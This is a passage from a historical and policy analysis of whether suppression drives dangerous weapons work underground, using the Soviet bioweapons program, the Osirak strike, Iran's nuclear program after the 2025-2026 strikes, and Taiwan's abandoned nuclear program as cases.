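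Four accidents are too few to support a strong conclusion about whether the treaty made accidents more likely. The program ran for about 64 years, and the treaty covered the last 17. If accidents were equally likely in every year, there would still be a nearly 30% chance that at least two of the four fell in those 17 years. The program was also far larger after 1971, so it would have had more accidents even with the same level of care. And historians know more about the later years because the defectors worked in the program then.

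The death tolls are an even worse guide to carelessness, because the same mistake could have killed nobody or many more people, depending on the weather. Compound 19 stood in the south of Sverdlovsk, and the wind blew the spores towards open country. A wind from the opposite direction would have carried them over the rest of the city.

The American program is another comparison, because it was lawful but largely secret until 1969. At Fort Detrick in Maryland, its main laboratory, the US Army counted 456 infections and three deaths among workers between 1943 and 1969. Nobody has documented an outbreak among people living nearby. This record seems better than the Soviet one, but no comparable count of Soviet laboratory infections exists, and the American figure may look high partly because the Army kept count.

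But in 1971, when the Soviet program seems to have caused the outbreak at Aralsk, it was as legal as the American program had been. Something other than illegality must therefore explain at least that part of the difference between their safety records. It might be the completeness of Soviet secrecy, weaker safety practice in Soviet industry generally, or a greater willingness to take risks with the public. The covert program also gave some attention to safety, since one of the genetic engineering projects described in Leitenberg's CISSM slides included drawing up safety requirements for the others.

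The treaty did make the Sverdlovsk accident more awkward to admit, because an honest account would have exposed a violation. American diplomats raised the accident six or seven times under Presidents Carter and Reagan, and the Soviet foreign ministry replied that they were harming the Biological Weapons Convention and destroying détente. Still, the treaty allowed work on vaccines, which officials at Compound 19 later claimed to have been doing. The government could have admitted an accident at a vaccine laboratory without admitting a violation. It would then have faced requests to visit, which may be why it blamed contaminated meat instead.

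Soviet officials also hid accidents when no treaty was at stake. They had concealed Aralsk, and for three decades they concealed the 1957 explosion of nuclear waste at Mayak. The habit may have outlasted the Soviet Union. On 2 October 2026 an employee of the anti-plague institute in Irkutsk, a public health laboratory, died after severe pneumonia, and news reports attributed the death to plague caught at work. Russian authorities denied any laboratory incident and reported negative tests for dangerous pathogens, according to WHO's *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026), but there is no confirmed diagnosis. Young (2026) reported in *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague* that officials had at first monitored nearly 200 of the worker's contacts. There may have been no accident, but outsiders cannot tell, even though the laboratory is a declared one.

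### How outsiders found out

American and British intelligence agencies suspected a Soviet program before the treaty took effect. According to NTI, they had identified Compound 19 and several other possible weapons sites but could not confirm what went on there. The Sverdlovsk accident strengthened their suspicions but did not confirm them. The United States first accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty in a compliance report to Congress in January 1984.

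Firm knowledge of the program came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain. Leitenberg dates the defection to October 1989. Over several months of debriefing him, the two governments learned that they had badly underestimated the program, especially its nominally civilian half.

On 15 May 1990 the United States and Britain protested privately and asked to settle the matter without public discussion. Leitenberg thinks they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev, who was losing control of the country. Lev Zaikov, the Central Committee secretary for the defence industry, sent Gorbachev a three-page memorandum that described the program but included some falsehoods. Gorbachev told the Western governments that he would look into it, and later told them that there were no such weapons. When Alibek brought the official written denial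 to the foreign ministry, Deputy Minister Viktor Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

Western teams first visited Soviet sites in 1991. Their hosts denied everything, and after visiting American laboratories in return, Soviet officials accused the United States of running its own program. The denials continued until the Soviet government fell. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program early in 1992 and ordered its end by decree on 11 April. He had been Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the 1979 epidemic, and in May 1992 a Moscow newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible for it. Later that year a second defector arrived from Pasechnik's old institute, and in the autumn Alibek, who knew more about Biopreparat as a whole than Pasechnik did, defected to the United States.

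The violation had lasted four years when the accident gave outsiders their first physical evidence of it, 14 and a half when Pasechnik gave them firm knowledge, and 17 when Russia admitted it. Leitenberg's figure of 18 years of successful cheating fits the period from the treaty's signing in April 1972 to the protest of May 1990.

Satellite photographs could show that a site was large, guarded or oddly placed, and the agencies had drawn up a fairly good list of such sites. But photographs could not show what the buildings were for, because from above a weapons plant could pass for a vaccine plant. The agencies needed somebody who could tell them, and an institute director could also explain how the institutes fitted together and who gave the orders.

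The Soviet program offers mixed evidence on whether large secret projects will eventually be exposed. It employed about 65,000 people, yet the treaty had been in force for more than fourteen years before the first senior employee defected. The closed borders and layers of cover stories worked for that long. But the civilian disguise had a weakness, because Biopreparat's scientists could deal with Western colleagues and suppliers only if some of them travelled. Pasechnik defected on a business trip to France.

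### The Trilateral Statement

In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Russia admitted the Soviet violation, promised access to its military sites, and agreed to mutual visits to other sites. The mutual visits took place between 1992 and 1994 and, according to Leitenberg, confirmed what the Americans and British already believed about the program.

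Western inspectors never reached the military laboratories. Russian negotiators insisted on first settling definitions and rules for the visits, which Leitenberg regards as a deliberate way to prevent them. The negotiators also demanded equal access, including to the American military's medical laboratories overseas and, as the Congressional Research Service describes, to private drug companies. Equal access is a normal principle in arms control, and the three governments had accepted it in the statement. But the demand gave the Russian defence ministry a way to stall, because drug companies had trade secrets to protect and the American government could not easily open the companies to foreign officers. The process ended in 1996.

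Yeltsin left the program's managers in place, which caused much of the trouble. Several officers who had run the program took charge of Russia's biological defence work and of the commission meant to oversee disarmament. The commission's chairman publicly doubted that the Sverdlovsk infection had come from the compound. Yeltsin promised to dismiss the officials responsible but never did. Leitenberg cannot decide whether Yeltsin was insincere or incompetent.

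The civilian side shrank anyway. Biopreparat's main bacteriological institute, at Obolensk, lost 54 percent of its staff between 1990 and 1996, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Yeltsin's decree contributed, but so did the collapse of the Russian economy, which left the government unable to pay its scientists. Foreign pressure therefore doesn't explain all of the decline.

Russia says that it has no biological weapons and does no illegal work on them. In its annual report on arms control compliance, the State Department (2025) assessed that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and is violating the treaty. In its view, Russia absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it. The unclassified evidence is circumstantial, and includes expensive renovations at the military virology institute in Sergiyev Posad, incomplete declarations under the treaty, and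 Russian legislation that makes it a crime to disclose information about the old program. A government with a purely defensive program and a strong dislike of foreign scrutiny might do all of that too. American officials may have better evidence they have not published. The military sites, which Russia promised in 1992 to open, remain closed.

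## Iraq and Iran after attacks on their nuclear sites

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that Iraq had bought from France in 1976 and had not yet started up. Iraq's covert nuclear weapons program came after the attack, whereas the Soviet biological weapons program was secret long before the treaty that banned it. This order of events makes Osirak the best historical evidence for the idea that suppression drives dangerous work underground.

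### What the attack on Osirak started

Iraq belonged to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the reactor was under safeguards. Under these, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and accounting to check that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Iraq said the reactor was for science, but Israel's leaders were convinced that it supported a secret weapons program. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, they also wanted to strike before the reactor was running, because bombing it later might have caused a meltdown.

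In *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) drew on new Iraqi sources to conclude that the attack on Osirak "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist", but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route.

Before Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq's nuclear program was drifting, according to an article summarized in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. Iraq was acquiring skills and equipment that might one day have helped it build a bomb, but political support for a weapon was "inconsistent at best" and the reactor was badly suited to a weapons program. The IAEA later judged that monitoring the reactor and accounting for its fuel would have been a serious obstacle to misuse. Within months of the attack, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention and put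 him in charge of a secret effort to enrich uranium, which could supply bomb material without a reactor.

The usual figures for the program's growth come from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected in the 1990s. Hamza told CNN in 2003 that the program had 400 people and $400 million invested before the attack, and 7,000 people and $10 billion afterwards.

These numbers are weak evidence. Hamza gave them from memory, in round figures, two decades after the attack. The dollar amounts are total investments, not annual budgets, so they don't show how quickly spending rose. In 2002, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons program, Hamza also told the US Senate that the country could have enough material for three nuclear weapons by 2005. And comparing 1981 with 1991 doesn't separate the attack's effect from growth that would have happened anyway.

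It is much better established that Iraq's nuclear program grew a great deal. *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, in The American Conservative, recounts that the program's extent surprised UN inspectors when they entered Iraq in 1991. The article argues against bombing Iran, but people on both sides of the Osirak debate accept that the program grew substantially.

### The case for the strike

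Some defenders of the attack reply that Iraq already wanted a bomb, and captured Iraqi records support them. In the late 1970s Saddam said that Arab states needed nuclear weapons so that Israel could not use its own to halt an Arab advance. This is compatible with Braut-Hegghammer's finding, because a leader can want a bomb for years without giving anyone the orders or the money to build one. But it makes it harder to believe that Iraq would have remained a harmless buyer of research reactors.

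Other defenders of the raid argue that it delayed Iraq's nuclear program. The political science blog Duck of Minerva quotes a claim that the raid halted Saddam's nuclear ambitions "forever, as it turned out", and contrasts it with the work of Dan Reiter, a political scientist at Emory University. The raid did not end those ambitions, since Iraq's enrichment program ran for most of the following decade. It is reasonable to claim a delay, because Iraq lost its reactor, had to start again with a method it had not mastered, and still had no bomb ten years later.

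How much that delay mattered depends on how soon Osirak would have led to a bomb, which probably would not have been soon. The reactor was poorly equipped for making bomb material, French technicians worked at the site, and France could have stopped supplying fuel if it had caught Iraq cheating. The attack therefore slowed a route that Iraq had barely started down, and Iraq then put far more effort into a different route.

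It is harder to know whether Saddam would have ordered a nuclear weapons program without the raid on Osirak. Iraq had invaded Iran in September 1980, and by 1982 Iranian troops were advancing into Iraq. Saddam turned to chemical weapons in that war even though no one had bombed a chemical plant. He might well have ordered a nuclear weapons program a year or two later even with Osirak intact. Braut-Hegghammer's sources are strong evidence that the order followed the attack, but they can't show that he wouldn't have given it otherwise. If he would have, the raid made the program start earlier but also destroyed a reactor that might have helped it.

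Secrecy usually makes a project less likely to succeed (r′ is below r), but Iraq may be an exception. The declared program had little chance of producing a weapon because nobody had clearly ordered one, whereas the covert program had a direct order from the president and plenty of money. Braut-Hegghammer describes the covert program's "gross inefficiencies", as one would expect of secret work, but finds that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade after the attack.

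Iraq never built a nuclear weapon because Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and lost the war that followed. Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor did not cause that invasion. If he had not invaded, Iraq might have had a bomb within a few years, and few people would now call the strike a success.

Israel's other attack of this kind turned out better for Israel. In 2007 its aircraft destroyed a reactor that North Korea had helped Syria build, and nobody has found a large secret program that followed. Syria had hidden the reactor from the start, so there were no inspections to lose. It also had less money and far fewer nuclear scientists than Iraq, and a civil war began there in 2011.

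### What the statistics cover

Two attacks cannot support a general rule. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear sites or seriously considered it, and tested which conditions made an attack more likely. Governments were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Fuhrmann and Kreps found no support for the common view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation holds attackers back.

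One of the study's measures, violent conflict between the two countries, had an estimated effect of 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006 and a 95 percent interval from about 0.9 to 4.8. A later team reran the original data and code and got the same estimate and standard error, according to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts. Violent conflict clearly makes an attack more likely, but the true effect could be several times larger or smaller. The rerun confirmed the calculation but did not establish whether the model was right.

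The study explains why governments attack but does not measure what attacks achieve. It still matters for the argument about suppression because governments evidently attack the programs they fear most. Whatever made a program frightening may also make it grow after an attack, so a simple comparison of bombed and unbombed programs could make bombing look worse than it is. Attackers also prefer targets they think they can destroy, which biases the comparison in bombing's favor.

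In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann examine whether bombing affects proliferation. They count an attack only if a state used force against facilities related to a weapons program and meant to delay the development of nuclear weapons. Few cases meet that definition. In the chapter *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear targets since 1941, many of them during larger wars. With so few cases, no statistical method can reliably separate the effects of the bombing from those of the surrounding war.

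The Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes from past attacks that limited strikes may halt a program for a while, but that a country with advanced nuclear skills may respond by trying harder. The brief also warns that an attack can push a program underground and give the attacker "a false sense of security". Both happened in Iraq's case, and foreign governments believed for much of the 1980s that the problem had gone away.

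### Inspectors in Iraq after 1991

The Iraqi program stayed hidden for about ten years, although IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha throughout. Safeguards at the time covered only the material and buildings that a government had declared. Iraqi scientists did weapons work elsewhere on the same site, where the inspectors had no right to look.

The Gulf War bombing did not uncover Iraq's nuclear program either. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the war began in January 1991, and inspectors later identified more than twenty.

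After the war the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to reveal and give up its banned weapons. Severe economic sanctions would stay in place until Iraq complied, and inspectors had the right to go almost anywhere. Iraqi officials hid equipment from them and soldiers fired warning shots. In September 1991 a team found papers describing the weapons program and refused to hand them back, so Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days, but the inspectors kept the papers. Inspectors demolished the main weapons buildings, and by early 1994 they had sent the last of Iraq's bomb-grade uranium out of the country. In 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons industries, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then released a large archive it had hidden.

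This worked. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators searched Iraq for more than a year and concluded that it had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and not restarted it.

Few people outside Iraq believed at the time that it had disarmed, partly because it had secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons in 1991 without inspectors present or good records, and later struggled to prove that they were gone. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and stayed out for almost four years. Intelligence agencies that had missed an entire program in the 1980s were determined not to miss another, and they read ambiguous purchases as signs of one. Inspectors returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program, and the United States invaded less than two weeks later.

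A ban or an attack can therefore do harm even if only the third claim is true, that secret work is harder to monitor. Iraq had no secret nuclear work left to monitor, but outsiders could not be sure of that, and their doubt helped to start a war.

The 1981 attack on Osirak and the pressure of the 1990s were both suppression, but the second was far harsher. Sanctions impoverished ordinary Iraqis for a decade. In the same period, however, inspectors with wide powers made it dangerous for Iraq to hide anything large and let other governments learn that the program had stopped. Iraq had no inspectors with such powers after the 1981 attack. The comparison is limited because Iraq accepted these inspections only because it had lost a war. Undefeated governments rarely agree to anything similar, although pressure short of an attack has ended secret programs elsewhere, including in Taiwan.

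### Iran builds inside a mountain

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, with its main halls below ground. Enrichment raises the share of the kind of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while weapons-grade uranium is around 90 percent. The same machines, called centrifuges, can produce either, so Natanz was dual-use.

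Iran's silence about the construction was not clearly illegal, because the original rule normally required a government to describe a new plant to the IAEA only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But Iran had concealed experiments that it was required to declare. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised nuclear weapons program until 2003, which Iran has always denied.

Pressure explains at most part of Iran's early nuclear secrecy. The United States had spent years persuading other countries not to sell Iran nuclear technology, which pushed Iranian buyers towards the black market. Iraqi aircraft had also bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s. But a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that wants to design a bomb has to do it in secret even if no one is threatening it.

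Iran's second enrichment plant is a clearer case. In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced that Iran was building it inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, apparently because it had learned that the site was about to be exposed. Iranian officials told the agency that threats of military attack had grown and that the country needed a protected site. A government planning a secret bomb factory would have given the same explanation, but Israel and the United States really were discussing an attack, and building inside a mountain is an expensive precaution if an attack is unlikely.

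Fordow shows that a nuclear site can be buried without staying secret. Threats of attack led Iran to build the plant under rock, where it would be harder to destroy. The plant was secret for two or three years, though Western intelligence agencies knew about it for part of that time. Its exposure in 2009 turned it into a declared site, which IAEA inspectors visited regularly until June 2025.

### The agreement of 2015 and its collapse

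Years of sanctions and negotiations led to an agreement in July 2015. Iran accepted low limits on its centrifuges and its uranium stock, agreed not to enrich at Fordow for fifteen years, and let inspectors into the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. As in Iraq after 1991, other governments combined pressure with inspections, but this time they also lifted sanctions in return.

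President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, objecting among other things that the deal's main limits would expire. The criticism was fair, since some limits would have begun to lapse in the mid-2020s, but the withdrawal ended them much sooner. Iran waited a year, then exceeded them one after another, announcing most steps in advance. It began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

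Renewed pressure thus made the program larger without making most of it secret. Iran wanted other governments to see what it was doing, because the growing stockpile gave it something to bargain with. But some of the work became less visible. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that in February 2021 Iran stopped giving early notice of new plants, stopped applying an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, and closed its centrifuge workshops to them.

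Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) notes that the agency had admitted in May 2025, before any bombing, that it no longer had continuity of knowledge about the state of the program. Inspectors could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had made or where all of them were, but they could still measure the uranium.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran notified the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to see it on 13 June. Israel started bombing that morning and continued until 24 June. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety.

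The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be working at the time, Murphy reported for Reuters in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank that studies nuclear programs, estimated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left those plants with "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

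The attacks also left inspectors unable to keep track of Iran's enriched uranium, which they had tracked closely until then. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent on the day the attacks began, and it had verified 432.9 kilograms of that, or 98 percent.

| | Before the strikes | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60 percent | 440.9 kg, almost all of it verified | Amount and location unknown |
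| Three working enrichment plants | Under regular inspection | Destroyed or badly damaged, no inspections since |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared on 12 June 2025, never inspected | Exact location and condition unknown |
| Centrifuge workshops | No access since February 2021 | Still no access |
| Undamaged nuclear sites | Open to inspectors | Inspections only at the Bushehr power plant |

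Diplomats think the new enrichment plant in the third row is in a targeted tunnel network at Isfahan, but a senior diplomat said its location was still unknown, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has told the IAEA that the plant was attacked, but not whether there was uranium inside. If the bombing had begun a day later, inspectors would have known the plant's location.

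### Inspectors' access since then

Iran restricted inspections after the June 2025 attacks but did not end them. Its president signed a law on 2 July suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but inspectors were back at Bushehr by the end of August, and in September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on inspection procedures for all of Iran's declared sites. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records that inspectors had visited twelve of the thirteen undamaged facilities at least once by late February 2026. The thirteenth was a power station in the early stages of construction that held no nuclear material.

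The damaged sites remained closed throughout. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement in November 2025, the day the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium. By then the UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 agreement were back in force, so Iran was under pressure from sanctions as well as bombing. In February 2026 agency staff saw in commercial satellite images regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and activity at Natanz and Fordow. They asked to visit Isfahan but got no access.

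On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. They mainly targeted the military, but some hit nuclear sites, including the entrance buildings at Natanz. The agency stopped all inspections once more.

A memorandum ended the war in June. American officials cited in the Associated Press's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) said it required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium. Agence France-Presse's *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US* (2026) reported that the United States announced a few days later that Iran would invite inspectors back. Five months later, the inspectors had returned only to Bushehr. Iran has repeated that its enriched uranium will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists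 Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal, and he moved Vice President JD Vance off the negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

Each side blames the other for the loss of access. Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency said that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Iranian state-owned Press TV. The agency replies that a country cannot make its treaty obligations conditional on the removal of threats. The United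 States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling and point out that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out.

The agency is right about the law, but Iran's explanation for its secrecy deserves some weight. A government that expects more bombing has good reason not to tell anyone where its uranium is, because an inspector's report would also help an attacker choose targets. For months, Iran kept admitting inspectors to undamaged sites while keeping them out of the bombed ones. This is consistent with Iran's explanation, but also with Iran hiding what survived the bombing.

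### Burial and lost access against destroyed capacity

People who think the strikes backfired can point to Iran's enriched uranium. IAEA officials and Western governments believe that most of the uranium enriched to 60 percent survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* (2026). The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. By that measure, a tenth of it is enough for one bomb, so the strikes could have destroyed or buried 90 percent and still left a serious danger. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, but nobody outside Iran has checked this stockpile for almost a year and a half. In June 2026, Grossi told the board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge (IAEA, 2026).

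That gap will be hard to close even if Iran cooperates. Former officials expect verification to be a "heavy slog", Furlong reports in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*. Inspectors may have to dig through collapsed tunnels, and if they find less than 440.9 kilograms, they will have to work out whether bombs scattered the rest or someone removed it. Iraq had the same problem with the weapons it secretly destroyed in 1991, and could not persuade its enemies that they were gone.

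But uranium at 60 percent is not yet weapons-grade, and Iran has lost the plants that could most easily have enriched it further. Before June 2025 it had thousands of working centrifuges and could have done so within weeks. Now it would have to run a hidden plant, with surviving or newly made centrifuges, without foreign intelligence agencies noticing. Israeli intelligence has penetrated Iran deeply enough to locate and kill many of its senior officials. No agency or government has publicly confirmed that Iran has resumed enrichment anywhere. In the earlier arithmetic, r′ is probably well below r for the next year or two.

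Estimates of the delay vary. A leaked American intelligence assessment in June 2025 put it at a few months, while the Pentagon said soon afterwards it was one to two years. If the Pentagon was right, most of the time gained by the first attack has already passed, though the second war presumably added some. The attack on Osirak suggests that how a country uses the delay matters more than its length. Iraq spent the next ten years building a larger program, and Iran starts with far more knowledge than Iraq had in 1981.

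Whether Iran will do the same depends on a decision that outsiders can't observe. American intelligence chiefs said in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. For years it had stopped just short of building one, perhaps hoping to deter an attack without provoking one. Two wars and the death of their supreme leader give Iranian officials strong reason to think that this policy failed, but equally strong reason to think that Israel and the United States would discover and destroy a bomb project.

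Without the strikes, Iran would probably have remained weeks from producing weapons-grade uranium. Its stockpile would have kept growing, and inspectors could have counted the stockpile but not the centrifuges. American and Iranian negotiators planned to meet on 15 June 2025, and they might or might not have agreed on limits. Compared with that situation, the strikes probably reduced the danger, but outsiders can no longer measure it. Both the danger and the uncertainty are greater than in 2016, when Iran's program was well inspected under the 2015 agreement. The United States withdrew from that agreement while the International Atomic Energy Agency was still reporting that Iran complied.

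Neither country provides much evidence on whether secret work is less careful. Iraq's covert program had no known accident comparable to the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk. In Iran, the most obvious safety risks came from the attacks. Strikes around Bushehr in the 2026 war damaged a structure about 350 metres from a working power reactor.

With no inspectors at the damaged sites, foreign governments depend mainly on satellites and spies. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program, and Iran has complained about the reward in a letter to the IAEA.

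## Taiwan and other secret nuclear programs that pressure ended

Taiwan worked secretly towards a nuclear weapon for about two decades and stopped in 1988, when the United States demanded it. Iraq responded to the bombing of its reactor by building a larger covert program. Taiwan also continued some work in secret under pressure, but that work shrank and never produced a bomb.

### A secret program behind a civilian one

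China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. According to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan’s Nuclear History*, a declassified CIA estimate directly links that test to Taiwan's decision to set up the Chungshan Institute, the military research body where the weapons work began. American officials knew of the effort by June 1966.

Taiwan had reason to hide the work before the United States objected to it. In *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, Albright and Stricker recount that Beijing threatened to take the island by force if Taipei ever developed nuclear weapons. Fear of being stopped therefore helps explain the secrecy. But a government facing that threat would hardly have built a bomb openly, so American pressure did not turn a declared weapons program into a covert one.

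Taiwan used a civilian nuclear energy program as cover for its weapons program. In the late 1960s it obtained a research reactor from Canada, the same model that India used to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. The reactor was under safeguards. Taiwan needed a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from the spent fuel, and its attempts to buy one abroad alerted the Americans.

*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) presents the declassified American record. In 1972 the CIA judged that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device, but doubted that it would test or stockpile weapons, because that might alienate the United States. The next year American officials learned that Taiwan had approached Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant. Taiwan's foreign minister assured them that his government had "definitely dropped"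 the idea, but William Gleysteen, the second-ranking American diplomat in Taipei, told Washington that he could not guarantee it.

### Three rounds of promises

By September 1976 the State Department had what it called conclusive evidence that Taiwan's Institute for Nuclear Energy Research (INER) was secretly trying to acquire reprocessing technology. The department protested, and Taiwan promised in writing to stop all such activity. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo repeated the promise in person and offered to pay for American scientists to live in Taiwan and work anywhere in its nuclear program.

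Four months later the State Department learned that INER was in touch with a Dutch company about the same technology. An American team inspected Taiwan's nuclear sites in January 1977. At about the same time an inspector, probably from the IAEA, found an opening in the reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover. Nobody found that Taiwan had diverted material through it, but the United States now demanded much more than a promise. Taiwan had to suspend the reactor, hand over its plutonium, and give up any work the Americans thought could be applied to a nuclear explosive. Chiang accepted in April. Only a few people at INER knew why the reactor had stopped, and the rest heard that it was down for routine maintenance.

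In the summer of 1978 another American team visited the Chungshan Institute, whose director had not wanted the visit, and found signs of secret work on enriching uranium. Chiang complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but within a week he gave a broader promise than before. According to the National Security Archive, the American embassy still concluded that year that Taiwan was preserving its option to build nuclear weapons.

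In 1979, Taiwan could have seemed an example of displacement, because the Americans had objected to reprocessing at a civilian institute and two years later had found signs of enrichment at a military one. The declassified papers do not show whether the work had moved there or had been there all along, but they do show that each round of pressure deprived Taiwan of something it could not easily replace, such as a foreign supplier or a year of reactor time.

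American policy also gave Taiwan a stronger reason to want the bomb. Ambassador Leonard Unger warned in 1977 that Taiwan's nuclear decisions would depend on how secure it felt. In January 1979 the United States transferred recognition to Beijing, and its defence treaty with Taiwan was due to expire. At a defence symposium around that time, a senior Taiwanese official argued that the country should develop nuclear weapons and "need not keep the promise strictly and suffer", though others opposed him. By the mid-1980s, according to Albright and Stricker, Taiwan was aiming to be within three to six months of being able to build a weapon.

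### Chang Hsien-yi

Colonel Chang Hsien-yi was INER's deputy director and had trained at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. He was also a CIA informant, as Cheung describes in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. In January 1988 he disappeared with his family while on holiday, and the CIA helped him reach the United States. Decades later, he said he had worried about ambitious politicians, including military strongmen of any party, according to the Taipei Times (2017).

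American officials then visited INER and found a shielded laboratory for handling highly radioactive material, which violated Taiwan's earlier promises. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there. The United States insisted that Taiwan dismantle the laboratory, shut the research reactor for good and sign another memorandum renouncing weapons research. Chiang Ching-kuo had died that same month, so his successor, Lee Teng-hui, faced the demand. On 24 March, *The World* (1988), a news summary in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Taiwan had shut the reactor and stopped building a secret plant that could have produced plutonium. It identified Chang as the source.

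Taiwan has not revived the program. Hunter, in *The Changing Global Politics of Nuclear Weapons*, sees no sign that Taiwan will seek nuclear weapons, although it faces a far stronger China than it did in 1988.

### Why the pressure worked

Taiwan depended on the United States for its defence and for much of its nuclear industry. The defence treaty had ended by the 1980s, but the United States still supplied arms and had an interest in the island's survival. A 1978 law also let the president cut off nuclear exports to a country that broke its safeguards or its agreements with the United States, and Taiwan was then building nuclear power stations. Burr observes that the United States had no comparable influence over India or Pakistan, whose programs it was also trying to stop.

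Inspectors and informants made up for each other's weaknesses. The inspectors of the 1970s found enough to justify suspicion but could seldom prove what a laboratory was for. An informant can explain the purpose, but the government he accuses can deny it. In 1988 an informant had told the Americans what to look for, and they could go and see it. The Soviet defectors who exposed Biopreparat told Western governments at least as much, but those governments could not make Moscow open its military laboratories.

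The 1988 demand was also quick and easy to check, because anyone can see whether a reactor is running. The promises of 1976 and 1978 had mostly concerned what Taiwan would not do or intend. Acting within weeks left little time to move equipment or to organise opposition around a new president.

Taiwan's civilian program had provided cover for the weapons work, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program* says the government misused it with great skill. But the civilian program also brought in foreign inspectors and suppliers. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that civilian programs generally expose a country to outside scrutiny and pressure. A country building power reactors buys from foreign companies, has sites and scientists for intelligence agencies to watch, and usually accepts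 safeguards. It also has more to lose from sanctions, since when he wrote, thirty-one countries ran nuclear energy programs and only twelve made fuel rods for the most common kind of reactor. He counts twenty-eight countries that had a power reactor running or under construction at some point between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued a weapon.

On this account, a ban on civilian nuclear power would have made Taiwan's weapons work harder to find. That supports part of the case against suppression, because closing a declared program can remove the outsiders who would notice a covert one. The United States avoided this mistake in Taiwan by stopping particular activities while leaving the power stations alone.

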